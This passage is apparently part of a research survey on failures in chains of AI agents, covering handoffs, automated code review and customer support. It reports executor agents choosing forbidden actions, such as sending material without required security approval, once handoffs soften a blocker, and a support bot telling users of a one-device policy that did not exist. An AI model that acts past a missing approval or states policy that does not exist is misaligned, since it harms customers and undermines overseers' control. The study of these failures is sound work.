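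The 9.9% is a lower bound. Srivastava and colleagues counted a build as a handoff loss only if the orchestrator never sent the field name; if it sent the name after the coding agent had written the code, they counted the failure as a programming error. They chose field names because code either contains them or doesn't, but the orchestrator may also have left out a business rule or one of the user's answers, which a text search can't detect. But missing information doesn't always point to a bad handoff. The researchers also checked the format of the finished agents' answers and found 25 failures, none due to handoff loss. In 19 cases the orchestrator had never asked the user for the required fields, and in 6 the coding agent had the right information but made a mistake.

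### Constraints that turn into remarks

A handoff note can include everything the next agent needs and still mislead it. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company that wants to send a summary to a vendor before a deadline. A reviewing agent finds that the security team hasn't approved the summary, so nobody may send it yet. The handoff note mentions the missing approval but describes it as a formality that someone can complete afterwards. The next agent acknowledges that the approval is missing and sends the summary anyway.

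Sun and colleagues call a condition like this a blocker: until someone resolves it, certain actions are forbidden. They describe a blocker with four fields:

- the stop status, which makes clear that the action must not go ahead
- the prerequisite that is still missing, here the security approval
- the authority who can resolve it
- the fallback, a permitted action in the meantime, here a request for approval.

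#### How the blocker weakens

In the experiment, a reviewing agent with access to the full record identifies the blocker. A second model call writes the handoff, and an executing agent then chooses from a fixed set of actions. The executor sees the handoff and the goal of the task, but not the company's full policy or the true state of the approval. Sun and colleagues ran 1,296 episodes with six model configurations, on invented tasks such as exporting customer data, changing audit logs and sharing restricted documents. The reviewer identified the blocker correctly in every episode, so any later loss came from the handoff or the executor.

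Researchers compared handoffs that passed the blocker on directly with handoffs that rewrote it in one of five ways. A handoff counts as deactivating the blocker if it no longer makes the action depend on resolving the blocker, or if it omits important fields. The table gives one condition for each type of rewrite.

| Rewriting | What happens to the blocker | Deactivated | Forbidden action chosen |
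|---|---|---|---|
| None (direct transfer) | It keeps all four fields | 0% | 0% |
| Compression over several handoffs | Repeated shortening drops fields or turns the stop into a caveat | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Plan assimilation | It becomes an adjustment to a plan already under way | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Convergence (repeated low-risk framing) | The objection disappears into an apparent consensus | 76.4% | 33.3% |
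| Ownership deferral | A named duty becomes an optional check for someone later | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Precedent substitution | An earlier approval stands in for the current one | 38.3% | 24.2% |

Deactivating more blockers didn't always lead to more forbidden actions. Repeated compression deactivated the blocker in nearly every handoff, yet it led to about half as many forbidden actions as ownership deferral. One reason is that the definition of deactivation is strict, so a blocker can count as deactivated when only the fallback is lost, even though the note still includes the instruction to stop. Another may be that a compressed note contains too little information, while a deferred one gives the executor a reason to proceed, namely that somebody else will deal with the approval. A version of compression that kept a fixed structure deactivated 27.8% of blockers and led to no forbidden actions.

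Sun and colleagues used a partly automatic checker to decide whether a handoff had deactivated its blocker. To test the checker, they gave 240 handoffs to a panel of five language models that didn't know which condition each handoff came from. The panel's majority agreed with the checker 93% of the time on whether the blocker still constrained action. It agreed only 65% of the time on whether the handoff preserved the responsible authority, so those results are much less certain.

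#### Restoring the blocker

In a further experiment, Sun and colleagues tried to repair 64 handoffs, nearly all of them damaged. They ran each handoff through two versions of the executor, for 128 runs per condition. Without repair, the executor recognised the blocker in 6.2% of runs and chose a forbidden action in 85.2%. With all four fields restored, it recognised the blocker in 99.2% and never chose a forbidden action.

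Of the four fields, the stop status mattered most. When the researchers restored only the other three, 7.0% of runs still ended in a forbidden action, and recognition reached only 40.6%. When they left out any one of those three instead, forbidden actions stayed at zero. In a similar experiment with newly written handoffs, adding only the stop status reduced forbidden actions from 81.2% to zero, while adding only the prerequisite reduced them to 73.4%.

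The executor's instructions explain much of this contrast. Sun and colleagues told it to treat the handoff as authoritative, to choose a safe alternative when it met an explicit blocker, and to continue when it met only a caveat. A more cautious executor might have stopped at the caveat, and a more eager one might have ignored the blocker.

The other fields are also necessary. The executor can stop without knowing which approval is missing or who can grant it, but whoever picks up the case next will need that information to resume it.

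#### How a correct action can hide a damaged handoff

Sun and colleagues also changed the executor's instructions while leaving the damaged handoffs as they were. A mild instruction to check for visible authorisation reduced forbidden actions from 85.2% to 1.6%, and stricter versions reduced them to zero, though 95.3% of the handoffs still had a deactivated blocker.

A test that checked only the final action would have passed almost all of these runs. The executor compensated for the bad handoff, but another agent that reads the same note without the same instruction may not. The note may also end up in a shared memory, the plan for a later task or an audit record. A company that changed its executor's prompt could see forbidden actions appear even though nothing earlier in the chain had changed.

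Lighter damage can stay hidden without any special instruction. In another part of the study, light summarising deactivated a quarter of the blockers but caused no forbidden actions. What Sun and colleagues call a normal handoff deactivated every blocker, and 54.2% of runs ended in a forbidden action. A team that tested its chain with light summaries would see no forbidden actions and might conclude that summarising is safe.

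The tasks were synthetic, with fixed permissions and a short list of possible actions. The researchers steered the writer of each handoff towards a particular kind of rewriting, so the percentages measure how much damage each kind does, not how often agents rewrite constraints in these ways without steering. The researchers also simulated the compression over several handoffs by having one model write the whole sequence in a single response. Only a study of deployed chains could show how often agents turn real requirements into remarks.

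### Taking over unfinished work

Sometimes one agent takes over another's task midway, because the first agent ran out of time or a company wants a better model to finish the job. In programming, the second agent gets the files as the first agent left them. The files show what the first agent changed, but usually not why, what it tested, or which ideas it tried and rejected.

#### Handoff debt

In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) use the title phrase to mean the extra work an agent has to do when the previous agent's work is unclear or incomplete. They took 75 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses tests to check whether agents have fixed real issues in software projects. An agent based on the open model Qwen3.6-27B began each task. The researchers interrupted it at three points: after its first change to the source code, after its first test result, and after its first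 change following a failed test. Not every task reached all three, so this produced 181 unfinished tasks.

KC and Budathoki tested three successor models of similar size, with 724 runs each. Every successor received the original task and the files. In some runs it received nothing else. In others it also received the full log of the predecessor's events (actions by the model and responses from its tools), a free-form summary, or notes with fixed fields such as changed files, test results and open questions. The table gives the median number of events and the share of tasks solved.

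| What the successor received besides the task | Qwen | Gemma | Devstral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files only | 99 events, 46.4% | 49 events, 42.5% | 175 events, 34.3% |
| Files and full log | 41 events, 52.5% | 21 events, 49.2% | 73 events, 49.2% |
| Files and summary | 53 events, 51.4% | 33 events, 44.2% | 123 events, 43.6% |
| Files and structured notes | 55 events, 50.8% | 39 events, 43.6% | 125 events, 44.8% |

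The successor consistently saves a lot of effort. Even the full log, which made the opening prompt about twelve times as long, roughly halved the total tokens the successor read, because the successor had less to rediscover. The gains in solved tasks are smaller, and for Qwen and Gemma, the gains from summaries and structured notes were small enough that they could be due to chance.

These success rates include 61 handoffs, out of 181, in which the predecessor had already solved the task and the successor only had to avoid breaking it. In the 110 cases where the task still needed work and the predecessor hadn't broken anything, successors given only the files solved 13.6% to 23.6%, and those given the most helpful kind of context solved 23.6% to 28.2%.

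The debt was highest when the interruption came after a failed test. Successors given only the files then needed a median of 122 events with Qwen and 191 with Devstral. The predecessor had learned something from the failure, but the files didn't show how its latest change related to that failure.

#### The handoff tax

More history doesn't help every successor. In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026) studied users switching between a cheap model and a stronger, more expensive one in the middle of a task. They tested two pairs, Claude Haiku 4.5 with Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.6 Luna with GPT-5.6 Sol, on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They switched models in both directions at seven points, from very early to about halfway through a typical run by the first model. Each successor inherited the edited files and started with either the full history, a summary by the first model,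 a summary it wrote itself after reading the history, or no history. With two baselines for each pair, this came to 58,000 runs.

In the coding escalation experiment, the cheap model started and the strong model took over. The table gives the share of tasks solved and the average cost per task. It covers only tasks where a switch took place and averages the results over the seven switch points.

| Strategy | Haiku 4.5, then Opus 4.7 | Luna, then Sol |
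|---|---|---|
| Cheap model alone | 60.7%, $0.40 | 58.7%, $0.06 |
| Strong model alone | 79.2%, $0.72 | 83.7%, $0.47 |
| Switch with full history | 69.2%, $1.61 | 67.5%, $0.36 |
| Switch with cheap model's summary | 71.8%, $0.75 | 68.8%, $0.27 |
| Switch with strong model's summary | 69.6%, $0.98 | 68.8%, $0.43 |
| Switch with files only | 72.4%, $0.81 | 79.7%, $0.50 |
| Abandon the work and restart with strong model | 79.2%, $0.90 | 83.7%, $0.51 |

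When given the full history, the strong model recovered less than half of its advantage over the cheap one (47% for the Claude pair and 36% for the GPT pair). Ganz and colleagues call this loss of quality, together with the extra cost, the handoff tax. For the Claude pair, discarding the earlier work and starting again with Opus solved more tasks than continuing, at a little over half the price. For the GPT pair, restarting also gave better results but cost more than continuing.

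The strong model did best after a switch when it saw no history at all. But it still solved fewer tasks than after a clean restart, by about 7 percentage points for the Claude pair and 4 for the GPT pair. The likely reason is that the cheap model's edits were still in the files. (Ganz and colleagues didn't run the restarts separately. They took the success rate from the strong model's own runs and added the cost of the abandoned work.)

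When the strong model handed work to the cheap one, its history was useful. With Opus starting and Haiku taking over, the pair solved 65.6% of tasks with the full history and 60.9% without it, compared with 54.6% for Haiku alone. For the GPT pair, removing the history reduced the success rate from 81.0% to 75.4%. The cheap model also needed more steps without the history, presumably because it had to rediscover what the strong model had already found. Haiku took about 1.6 times as many steps with no history as it did with a summary by Opus.

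These results seem to conflict with those of KC and Budathoki, who found that a full log helped every successor. But the predecessor and successors in their study were all open models of 24 to 31 billion parameters, so a successor rarely had much better judgement than the agent whose log it was reading. They also told the successor to treat the log as historical evidence and to check the files before relying on it. Ganz and colleagues passed on the full history without indicating that another model had written it. That omission can't be the whole explanation, because their summaries were identified as coming from a previous agent, and the strong model still recovered at most 60% of its advantage with them.

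The results weaken the case for using cheap models in the early stages of a chain and relying on a strong one at the end to fix their mistakes. The strong model may start from the cheap model's mistaken interpretation of the problem, and it can't easily identify which parts to discard. However, both models in this experiment worked on the same task, while stages in a chain usually have different ones, so the effect may be larger or smaller in practice.

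A successor can often manage without its predecessor's reasoning, but it can't recover a requirement that appears only in a source it can't see. The results therefore don't mean that a handoff should contain as little as possible. In both coding studies, the successor always received the original task and could compare the inherited work with it, whereas the coding agent in AppSci-Bench had only the orchestrator's version of the task.

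Ganz and colleagues ran each task only once per configuration, and their costs depend on current prices. They also found that the pattern varies with the kind of task. On BrowseComp, a set of questions that require long web searches, GPT-5.6 Sol recovered almost 96% of its advantage when it took over with the full history, although a restart would still have been cheaper. In a third set of tasks, the user revealed the requirements gradually, and switching to the strong Claude model recovered 86% of its advantage, averaged over early, middle and late switches. The strong model was always the first to see the complete request, so the cheap model had less opportunity to settle on a wrong solution. Many support conversations also unfold this way, so switching to a stronger model may work better there than in coding.

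## Failures in automated code review

A reviewing agent may never see the original task, only another agent's description of the change. If that description is wrong, the review can be wrong too, even when the reviewing agent reads every changed line.

### A login change that passes review

The following hypothetical case extends one from Kamalı and colleagues, in which an agent mistakes a complex change to authorisation code for a routine adjustment.

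A user reports in an issue that a company's website logs people out whenever their phone switches from wifi to the mobile network. A project manager adds the requirement that changing the password must still end all open sessions, so that a thief who is already logged in loses access. The authoring agent fixes the network problem by moving the session checks from three files into one shared function, but drops the line that ends old sessions after a password change.

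The description agent receives a diff of mostly moved lines and describes the change as a cleanup of session code that doesn't affect behaviour. The linking agent searches for a matching issue, but the user's complaint about phones and networks scores below the threshold because it shares few words with the diff or the description. The linking agent therefore writes a new issue for combining duplicate session code.

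The change looks like routine backend work, so the next stage assigns it to an agent with general backend instructions. An agent with security instructions would have had to check when sessions end. The backend agent finds that the diff matches the description and the new issue, suggests a clearer variable name and recommends approval. The tests pass because none of them changes a password. The merge program requires one approval and passing tests, so it merges the change.

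This run contains two separate mistakes. The dropped line is an ordinary bug that code review should catch. The wrong description is the seed error of the review, because it led to the generated issue, the choice of reviewer and the weak review. Comparing the diff with the project manager's requirement would have exposed the bug, but only the first agent received that requirement.

Adding a person to the chain doesn't always stop an error. Kamalı and colleagues warn that automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine's output without checking it) can lead code authors to approve wrong descriptions and links. In their example, a code author approves a link between a small interface change and an unrelated issue. Later agents analyse the change against the wrong issue and choose reviewers with the wrong expertise. Similarly, to catch the error in the description of the login change, a developer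 would have to doubt a sentence that sounds plausible and is true of most of the diff.

### Why projects reject agents' pull requests

Much of the public evidence on agent-written code comes from one dataset, *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026), which contains 932,791 pull requests that five coding agents had produced on GitHub by 1 August 2025. For 33,596 of them, from projects with more than 100 stars, it also includes reviews, comments and the full pull request history.

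Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026) studied this smaller set in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* Projects merged 71.5% of the pull requests overall, but the rate was 84% for documentation, 64% for bug fixes and 55% for performance improvements. Unmerged pull requests tended to be larger, and each failed automated check lowered the odds of a merge by about 15%. The researchers also read a sample of 600 rejected pull requests to find out why each failed.

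| Main reason for rejection | Pull requests |
|---|---|
| Closed without meaningful human involvement | 228 |
| Duplicate of another pull request | 142 |
| Failed build or tests | 99 |
| Unwanted feature | 24 |
| Incorrect implementation | 19 |
| Incomplete implementation | 15 |
| Only setup or test content | 13 |
| Agent didn't follow the reviewer's instructions | 9 |
| Wrong task description | 7 |
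| Licence problem | 4 |
| Wrong branch | 2 |
| No longer accessible | 38 |

Reviewers rejected only 34 of these pull requests because the code was wrong or incomplete. Failed builds and tests stopped almost three times as many. The largest group failed before any person engaged with the code. The second largest duplicated work already in another pull request, which is more a coordination failure than a programming one.

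Wrong descriptions account for about 1% of the sample, but they may not be rare overall, because the sample includes only rejected pull requests. The login change would have counted as a success, since its wrong description helped it get merged. Li and colleagues list the consistency between agents' descriptions and their code changes as a question for future research.

There is some evidence that wrong descriptions mislead AI reviewers. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), a study of how well review agents detect bugs, reports cases in which the agents trusted misleading descriptions. These cases come from a qualitative analysis, which doesn't measure how common the problem is.

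In *Understanding Dominant Themes in Reviewing Agentic AI-authored Code*, Haider and Zimmermann (2026) looked at what reviewers objected to in 3,177 pull requests from the same dataset. The largest share of comments (38.5%) concerned functionality and logic, and only 2.9% concerned security. But security was the main theme in 5.6% of rejected pull requests, compared with 3.1% of accepted ones. Documentation showed the opposite pattern, at 6.4% of rejected pull requests and 12.5% of accepted ones. This suggests that projects ask for missing documentation to be fixed but reject changes with security problems, if a reviewer notices them. The differences are small, and the comments were sorted into themes by a language model whose labels matched a human's 79% of the time.

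All of these figures describe agents from before August 2025. Current agents may fail fewer tests, but better code wouldn't necessarily reduce the number of duplicate or unread pull requests.

### How many defects AI reviewers find

Researchers test AI reviewers by giving them pull requests with known problems and counting how many of the problems they find. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) uses issues that human reviewers raised in real pull requests. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) takes software issues from the SWE-Bench family of benchmarks and traces each defect back to a single pull request, which gives 584 cases. CRBugBench, the benchmark in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, has 1,800 review tasks from 98 open-source and two industrial repositories. It separates bugs that people found before the merge from those they found afterwards.

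| Benchmark | What the reviewer had to find | Share found |
|---|---|---|
| *Code Review Agent Benchmark* | Issues that human reviewers raised | About 40% |
| Pereira and colleagues | Known defects traced to one pull request | About 33% (strongest systems) |
| *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* | Bugs people found before the merge | 79.6% (best agent) |
| *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* | Bugs people found after the merge | 64.2% (best agent) |

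Differences between the tests probably explain much of this spread. They use different kinds of problems, and CRBugBench counts a bug as found if any of the agent's top five comments identifies it. Results also depend on the reviewer. Google's Gemini Code Assist found only 8.1% of the defects in the test by Pereira and colleagues. The table is therefore not good evidence of a trend, and no single figure in it represents the detection rate of AI review in general.

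The best agent on CRBugBench, which ran on Claude Opus 5, missed about 20% of the bugs that people caught before the merge and 36% of those they found only later. The second group is more relevant to a company that adds an AI reviewer to its human ones, and an agent that finds 64% of the bugs people let through could be very useful. A company that replaces its human reviewers with the agent would also let through the bugs that they would have caught and the agent misses.

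Human review isn't a high standard, though. Kamalı and colleagues cite earlier research in which 54% of reviews failed to detect bugs and about 44% of review feedback wasn't useful. An AI reviewer should be compared with the review a company would otherwise have had, which may be hurried.

Agents did worse on CRBugBench when a pull request was large or mixed different kinds of change, and when finding the bug required reasoning about distant parts of the code. In *CR-Bench* (2026), the predecessor of the benchmark by Pereira and colleagues, all four agents missed every memory defect, a type that usually becomes visible only when the program runs. They also had trouble with defects that depended on the environment or on other software outside the diff.

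They found severe defects more often than minor ones, but a severe defect can still be hard to see. Dropping the line in the login case could let a thief keep access to an account, yet the diff shows only that a line was removed. A reviewer needs the original requirement, or a good understanding of session security, to know that the line mattered.

#### A bug that passed human and automated review

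A production bug at Anthropic shows how much context can matter. On 26 March 2026, the company changed its coding tool, Claude Code, to clear the model's older reasoning from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. According to the company's account, quoted in Willison (2026), a bug cleared the reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session instead of once, which made Claude seem forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic reports that the change got past several human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests, automated verification and use by its own staff. It took the company more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and it fixed the bug on 10 April.

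Anthropic then reran its review tool on the pull requests that caused the bug. With access to all the repositories needed for complete context, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug, while Opus 4.6 didn't. In response, Anthropic added support for more repositories to the tool.

People took part in the original review, so this wasn't a failure of an agent-only chain. But it shows that many checks can all miss an error that appears only in an unusual situation, in this case a session that had been idle for an hour. The later test is weaker evidence because it covers one bug and Anthropic knew which pull requests to examine. It also didn't measure how many false alarms the same setup would raise on harmless changes.

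### Comments that developers reject

An AI reviewer can also report a problem that doesn't exist. Kamalı and colleagues describe how such an error could spread. A reviewing agent invents a concurrency bug (a fault that occurs when parts of a program run at the same time), and a second agent adds locks to fix it. The locks may work as intended, but they complicate the program for no reason.

*Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of how developers respond to such comments, analysed 31,073 comments from CodeRabbit that developers had answered. CodeRabbit is a review agent that had more than 200,000 installations on GitHub by March 2026. The comments came from 239 projects between September 2023 and September 2025. Developers accepted 36.4% of them, meaning they changed the code or opened an issue for later. They rejected 56.3%, and the remaining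 7.3% led to a discussion.

Developers' reasons for rejecting a comment depended on its subject. They rejected 35.8% of the comments about functional defects as invalid. The invalid category includes false alarms, redundant comments and suggestions outside the scope of the change, so only some of these comments had no basis in the code. In one example, CodeRabbit suggested something that the developer had already implemented. Comments about code structure and maintenance were less often invalid (25.1%) and more often conflicted with the project's own practices (31.6%).

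CodeRabbit made 332,693 comments in these projects, and developers replied to only 9% of them, so these figures are not adoption rates for AI review as a whole. Some developers may have followed a suggestion without replying, while others may never have read it. Developers can also dismiss valid warnings, so a rejection doesn't prove that a comment was wrong. Acceptance increased over the period, and newer versions may do better.

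Frequent false alarms could teach people to ignore an AI reviewer even when it is right. The evidence for this is indirect. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, cite research in which developers adopted AI suggestions far less often than human ones. Kamalı and colleagues cite a study in which reviewers with AI assistance reported more minor issues but no additional serious ones. These findings don't show that developers become less attentive over time. To test that, researchers would have to follow the same people and see whether they miss valid warnings more often after many false ones.

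Lin and colleagues propose filtering out comments that developers are likely to reject. Their best small language model predicted rejections with an F1 score of 76% (a measure that combines the share of rejections it found with how often its predicted rejections were right). The filter could reduce noise, but it is trained on which comments developers rejected rather than which were false. If a team tends to dismiss valid security warnings, a filter trained on its replies will learn to hide them.

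### When AI reviews AI

In the login case, agents handled every stage from writing to approval. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb tried to find out how often AI products review each other's code on GitHub. They used public data from January 2024 to mid-April 2026 and identified agents by the signatures they leave in text and account names.

They found 2,830,284 agent-written pull requests, of which 248,641 (8.8%) had at least one AI review. The product that wrote the code also reviewed it in 208,145 cases, and a different product did so in 45,269. Both counts include the 4,773 pull requests that had both kinds of review. The practice grew from fewer than 100 pull requests in the first quarter of 2025 to about 80,000 in the third.

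The high share of same-product reviews is mostly due to GitHub Copilot, which accounts for 166,442 of them. Pull requests by all other agents received about 41,700 same-product and 37,800 cross-product reviews. OpenAI's Codex reviewed its own pull requests about as often as other products reviewed them, while Claude Code and Cursor almost never reviewed their own.

The number of review comments gives no sign that products are lenient with their own code. Copilot left an average of 2.35 comments on its own pull requests and 1.49 on those of other products. Devin and Amazon Q showed similar gaps, and Codex showed almost none. However, a small number of pull requests with many comments produced most of the difference, and the pull requests may also have differed in size, language and type of project. A review with more comments is also not necessarily a better one.

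The study measures reviewers' behaviour, such as the number, type and timing of comments, but not whether the comments were correct or which bugs the reviewers missed. It also includes only AI reviews, so it can't show how many of the 248,641 pull requests reached a project without human review. That total also undercounts AI-to-AI review, because some agents leave no recognisable signature and the study doesn't cover private repositories.

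#### Do authors and reviewers share blind spots?

If a model tends to overlook a certain kind of bug when it writes code, it may overlook the same kind when it reviews code. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb couldn't test this, because public records rarely show which model a product used. Products can share a model or use several. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb propose an experiment that would plant known bugs in pull requests and compare reviewers based on the same model, a related model and an independent one.

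No published study appears to have compared how well a model detects bugs in its own code and in other code. The detection benchmarks don't settle the question. The bugs that Pereira and colleagues use come from established open-source projects, where people wrote most of the code, so they are weak evidence of how well a model finds its own mistakes. The closest evidence is the experiment on correlated errors by Bhardwaj and colleagues. It didn't involve review, but it is a good reason not to assume that a reviewer detects bugs at the same rate in code written by the same model as in other code.

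### When approval replaces review

An approval looks the same in the record whether the reviewer studied the code for an hour or clicked a button after ten seconds. A merge program accepts either as permission to merge, and later agents and developers may treat the approval as proof that the code is correct.

Some studies suggest that people review code less carefully when AI helped to write it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) finds that most open-source pull requests by people working with AI closed without an explicit review. Contributors who didn't own any of the code got their AI-assisted changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. The pattern was reversed for pull requests written without AI.

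Other evidence is more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that in open-source repositories for AI research and development, another person formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests without traceable AI use. The rate for AI pull requests was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared after weighting by contributor. Projects may therefore review AI code about as often as other code, with a few very active contributors lowering the average. For "fleet operators", presumably people who run many agents at once, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%, or to 40% counting only repositories active throughout.

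When people review AI-written code, they may spend more effort on it than on human-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code. It also cites research in which many AI-generated pull requests received no review. Both findings can be true if people review some changes closely and let others through unread.

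Test results, like approvals, can create false confidence. InfoQ (2026) describes another change to Claude Code, an instruction to keep the model's answers short. Anthropic released it after weeks of internal testing showed no problems. Broader tests later showed a 3% drop in quality, and the company withdrew the instruction. The earlier tests were accurate for what they measured, but they didn't cover the tasks the change affected.

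### Does less human review lead to worse code?

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the best available evidence against the expectation that companies relying on automated review see more failed changes. They should see more if automated review lets many more errors through. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked staff to double their output with AI within a year.

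| | Before or early in the period | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests with a human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with an AI review | About 19% | About 84% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment in review | About 39% | About 21% |
| Pull requests merged | 91% | 85% |

By the end, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored. The number of pull requests had tripled while the number of reviewers had grown by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. Most of the extra human reviews were approvals without a comment. The figures imply that between 16% and 32% of all pull requests had an AI review and no human one.

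Yet the share of pull requests that reverted (undid) an earlier merged change declined slightly. Once an AI-authored pull request was merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository within two weeks than a new feature. He and colleagues also call the merge rate essentially flat, although the share of pull requests that weren't merged rose from 9% to 15%. They interpret the results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

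That interpretation seems right, because a company that tripled its volume of changes and sharply reduced human review would probably have noticed if the new code had often broken its product in obvious ways. People were also still reviewing code. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, the AI-authored ones received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first human review to merge. But the company is an unusually favourable case, with many new repositories and no limits on AI spending, so the results may not carry over to older software or less prepared teams.

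Revert rates can still miss many errors. To revert a change, someone has to notice the problem, trace it to that change, and decide to undo it instead of writing a fix. Bug-fix pull requests per developer rose 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for pull requests overall. Some of those fixes may have repaired new AI-written code, but He and colleagues couldn't tell without data from the company's issue tracker. The login bug might never appear in either count, because the website would work normally for almost everyone, and a customer might not know why a thief could keep using their account.

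The company's use of AI also grew as the models improved. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 during the study, and developers may have produced fewer errors with them. A flat revert rate could mean that AI review worked as well as the human review it replaced, or that review became weaker while the code became better.

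## Failures in customer support and escalation

Tests catch some of the mistakes in code, but in customer support, often only the customer knows that the company got a case wrong.

### A duplicate charge handled as a cancellation

The following case is hypothetical. A customer buys a year's subscription to a music streaming service. Twenty days later she notices two identical payments on her card statement and writes, "You billed me twice for my subscription. Please cancel the extra one and give me my money back."

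The intake agent files the ticket under "cancellation" and summarises it as a request to cancel a subscription and get a refund. The policy agent retrieves the rules for cancellations, which allow a refund within 14 days of purchase. The action agent looks up the purchase date, finds that the 14 days have passed and refuses the refund. It doesn't open the list of payments, because the cancellation rules depend only on the date. The reply agent politely explains the 14-day limit and adds that the customer can keep listening until the end of the year. She doesn't answer within three days, so the closing stage marks the ticket as resolved.

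The policy agent found the correct rules for a cancellation, and the action agent applied them correctly. But the company charged the customer twice and owes her one payment back, regardless of its cancellation rules. No agent after intake looked at her message or the list of payments, either of which would have shown the double charge.

The mistake can also persist after the ticket closes. If the customer writes again, the intake agent may find the old ticket in her history, take the refund refusal as settled, and treat her new message as an appeal against it.

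### Misrouting

A chain misroutes a case when it sends the case to the wrong rules, tools or team. The intake agent is especially likely to make this mistake because it decides with the least information, often only the customer's opening message. In these messages, customers mix what happened with what they want done about it. In the example, "billed me twice" describes the problem, while "cancel" is only the customer's idea of a solution.

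Many agents commit to an answer without first asking a question. Ng, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* with ServiceBench, a benchmark of 2,500 scenarios based on real complaints to airlines, hotels, restaurants, retailers, and ride-hailing and delivery companies. A language model plays a customer who starts with a partial account and reveals more depending on how the agent responds. The researchers recorded when each agent first offered compensation and how much of the customer's story it had heard by then.

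| Agent's model | First offer in turn 1 | First offer in turn 2 | Share of the story known at first offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 30.8% | 48.2% | 26.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.6% | 17.0% | 20.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 92.0% | 4.8% | 18.7% |

Most models offered more compensation for serious complaints than for minor ones, so they could distinguish between them. When agents received the customer's full story at the start, they handled complaints better on all three benchmark measures: how they treated the customer, how they ran the process and how well the outcome fitted the complaint. Ng and colleagues conclude that agents use early compensation as an easy way to close a case. An intake agent that picks a category from the first message takes a similar shortcut, though the experiment didn't test classification.

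A customer's acceptance is weak evidence that the agent understood the case. In ServiceBench's retail scenarios, customers accepted Qwen3-32B's solution 94% of the time and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 86% of the time. Yet DeepSeek's handling scored higher, and Qwen offered about 60% more in compensation. GPT-5 assigned the scores and was also one of the agents tested, although Ng and colleagues compared its ratings with those of three other models and with human ratings. The benchmark has no human agents for comparison, and it doesn't include companies' policy manuals or transaction records, so an agent could ask about a duplicate payment but couldn't look it up.

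### Invented and misapplied policy

In the duplicate-charge case, the chain applies a real policy to the wrong problem. An agent can also state a policy that doesn't exist. The two best-known public incidents involved this second error, and each came from a single bot, not a chain.

In February 2024, a British Columbia tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger for its chatbot's wrong advice (*Moffatt v. Air Canada*). The passenger had asked about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that customers could claim the discount after buying a ticket, but another page on the airline's website ruled out claims after travel. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and held the company responsible for everything on its website.

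The other incident involved Cursor, an AI coding tool. In April 2025, some users found that it logged them out when they switched between computers. A support bot that signed its emails "Sam" told them that a new policy limited each subscription to one device. The news site Ars Technica reported that no such policy existed. A co-founder of the company apologised, but some users had already announced they were cancelling.

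The Cursor case is especially relevant to chains because the invented rule presented a real fault as intended behavior. A customer who reports a bug and is told it is policy may accept that answer, and the ticket can close without anyone investigating. In a chain, the policy agent could pass such a rule to the action agent, which couldn't distinguish it from a real one without opening the policy.

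Written procedures seem to help. In ServiceBench, GPT-5's average score rose from 3.45 to 3.92 out of 5 when it received a procedure for handling complaints. When Ng and colleagues added examples of earlier cases to the procedure, the score was only 3.58. They suspect the model had trouble reconciling the examples with the general instructions. This is a reason to be cautious about giving agents old tickets as guidance, especially if some contain mistakes like the refused refund.

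Changing the model can also make replies less reliable. When Nubank moved its card-delivery agent from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, Gupta and colleagues found that the new model didn't look up the customer's data before replying unless the instructions explicitly told it to, whereas GPT-4.1 had inferred this from context. Adding one instruction fixed the problem, and the GPT-5 version then did better with customers. But the same change in the middle of a chain could leave later agents relying on replies that weren't based on the customer's data.

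### How τ²-bench tests support agents

τ²-bench is the most widely used public test of support agents. Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, extended the earlier τ-bench, which covered an online shop and an airline, with technical support for a phone company. The agent gets a written policy and tools that read and change a database. A language model plays the customer. In the phone tasks, the customer has tools too, such as a switch for airplane mode on a simulated phone.

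If a customer writes that mobile data doesn't work, the agent has to find out why, change what it can on the company's side and guide the customer through the rest. A program then checks the final state, for example whether the phone is connected. The retail and airline tasks are graded by comparing the final database with the expected one, and some tasks are also graded on what the agent told the customer. Because grading relies mainly on the state of the system, an agent can't pass just by claiming that it solved the problem.

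In 2025, GPT-4.1 solved 34% of the phone tasks, o4-mini 42% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 49%. When Barres and colleagues let the agents control the customer's phone directly, the agents scored around 20 percentage points higher than when they had to guide the customer, so much of the difficulty lay in communication.

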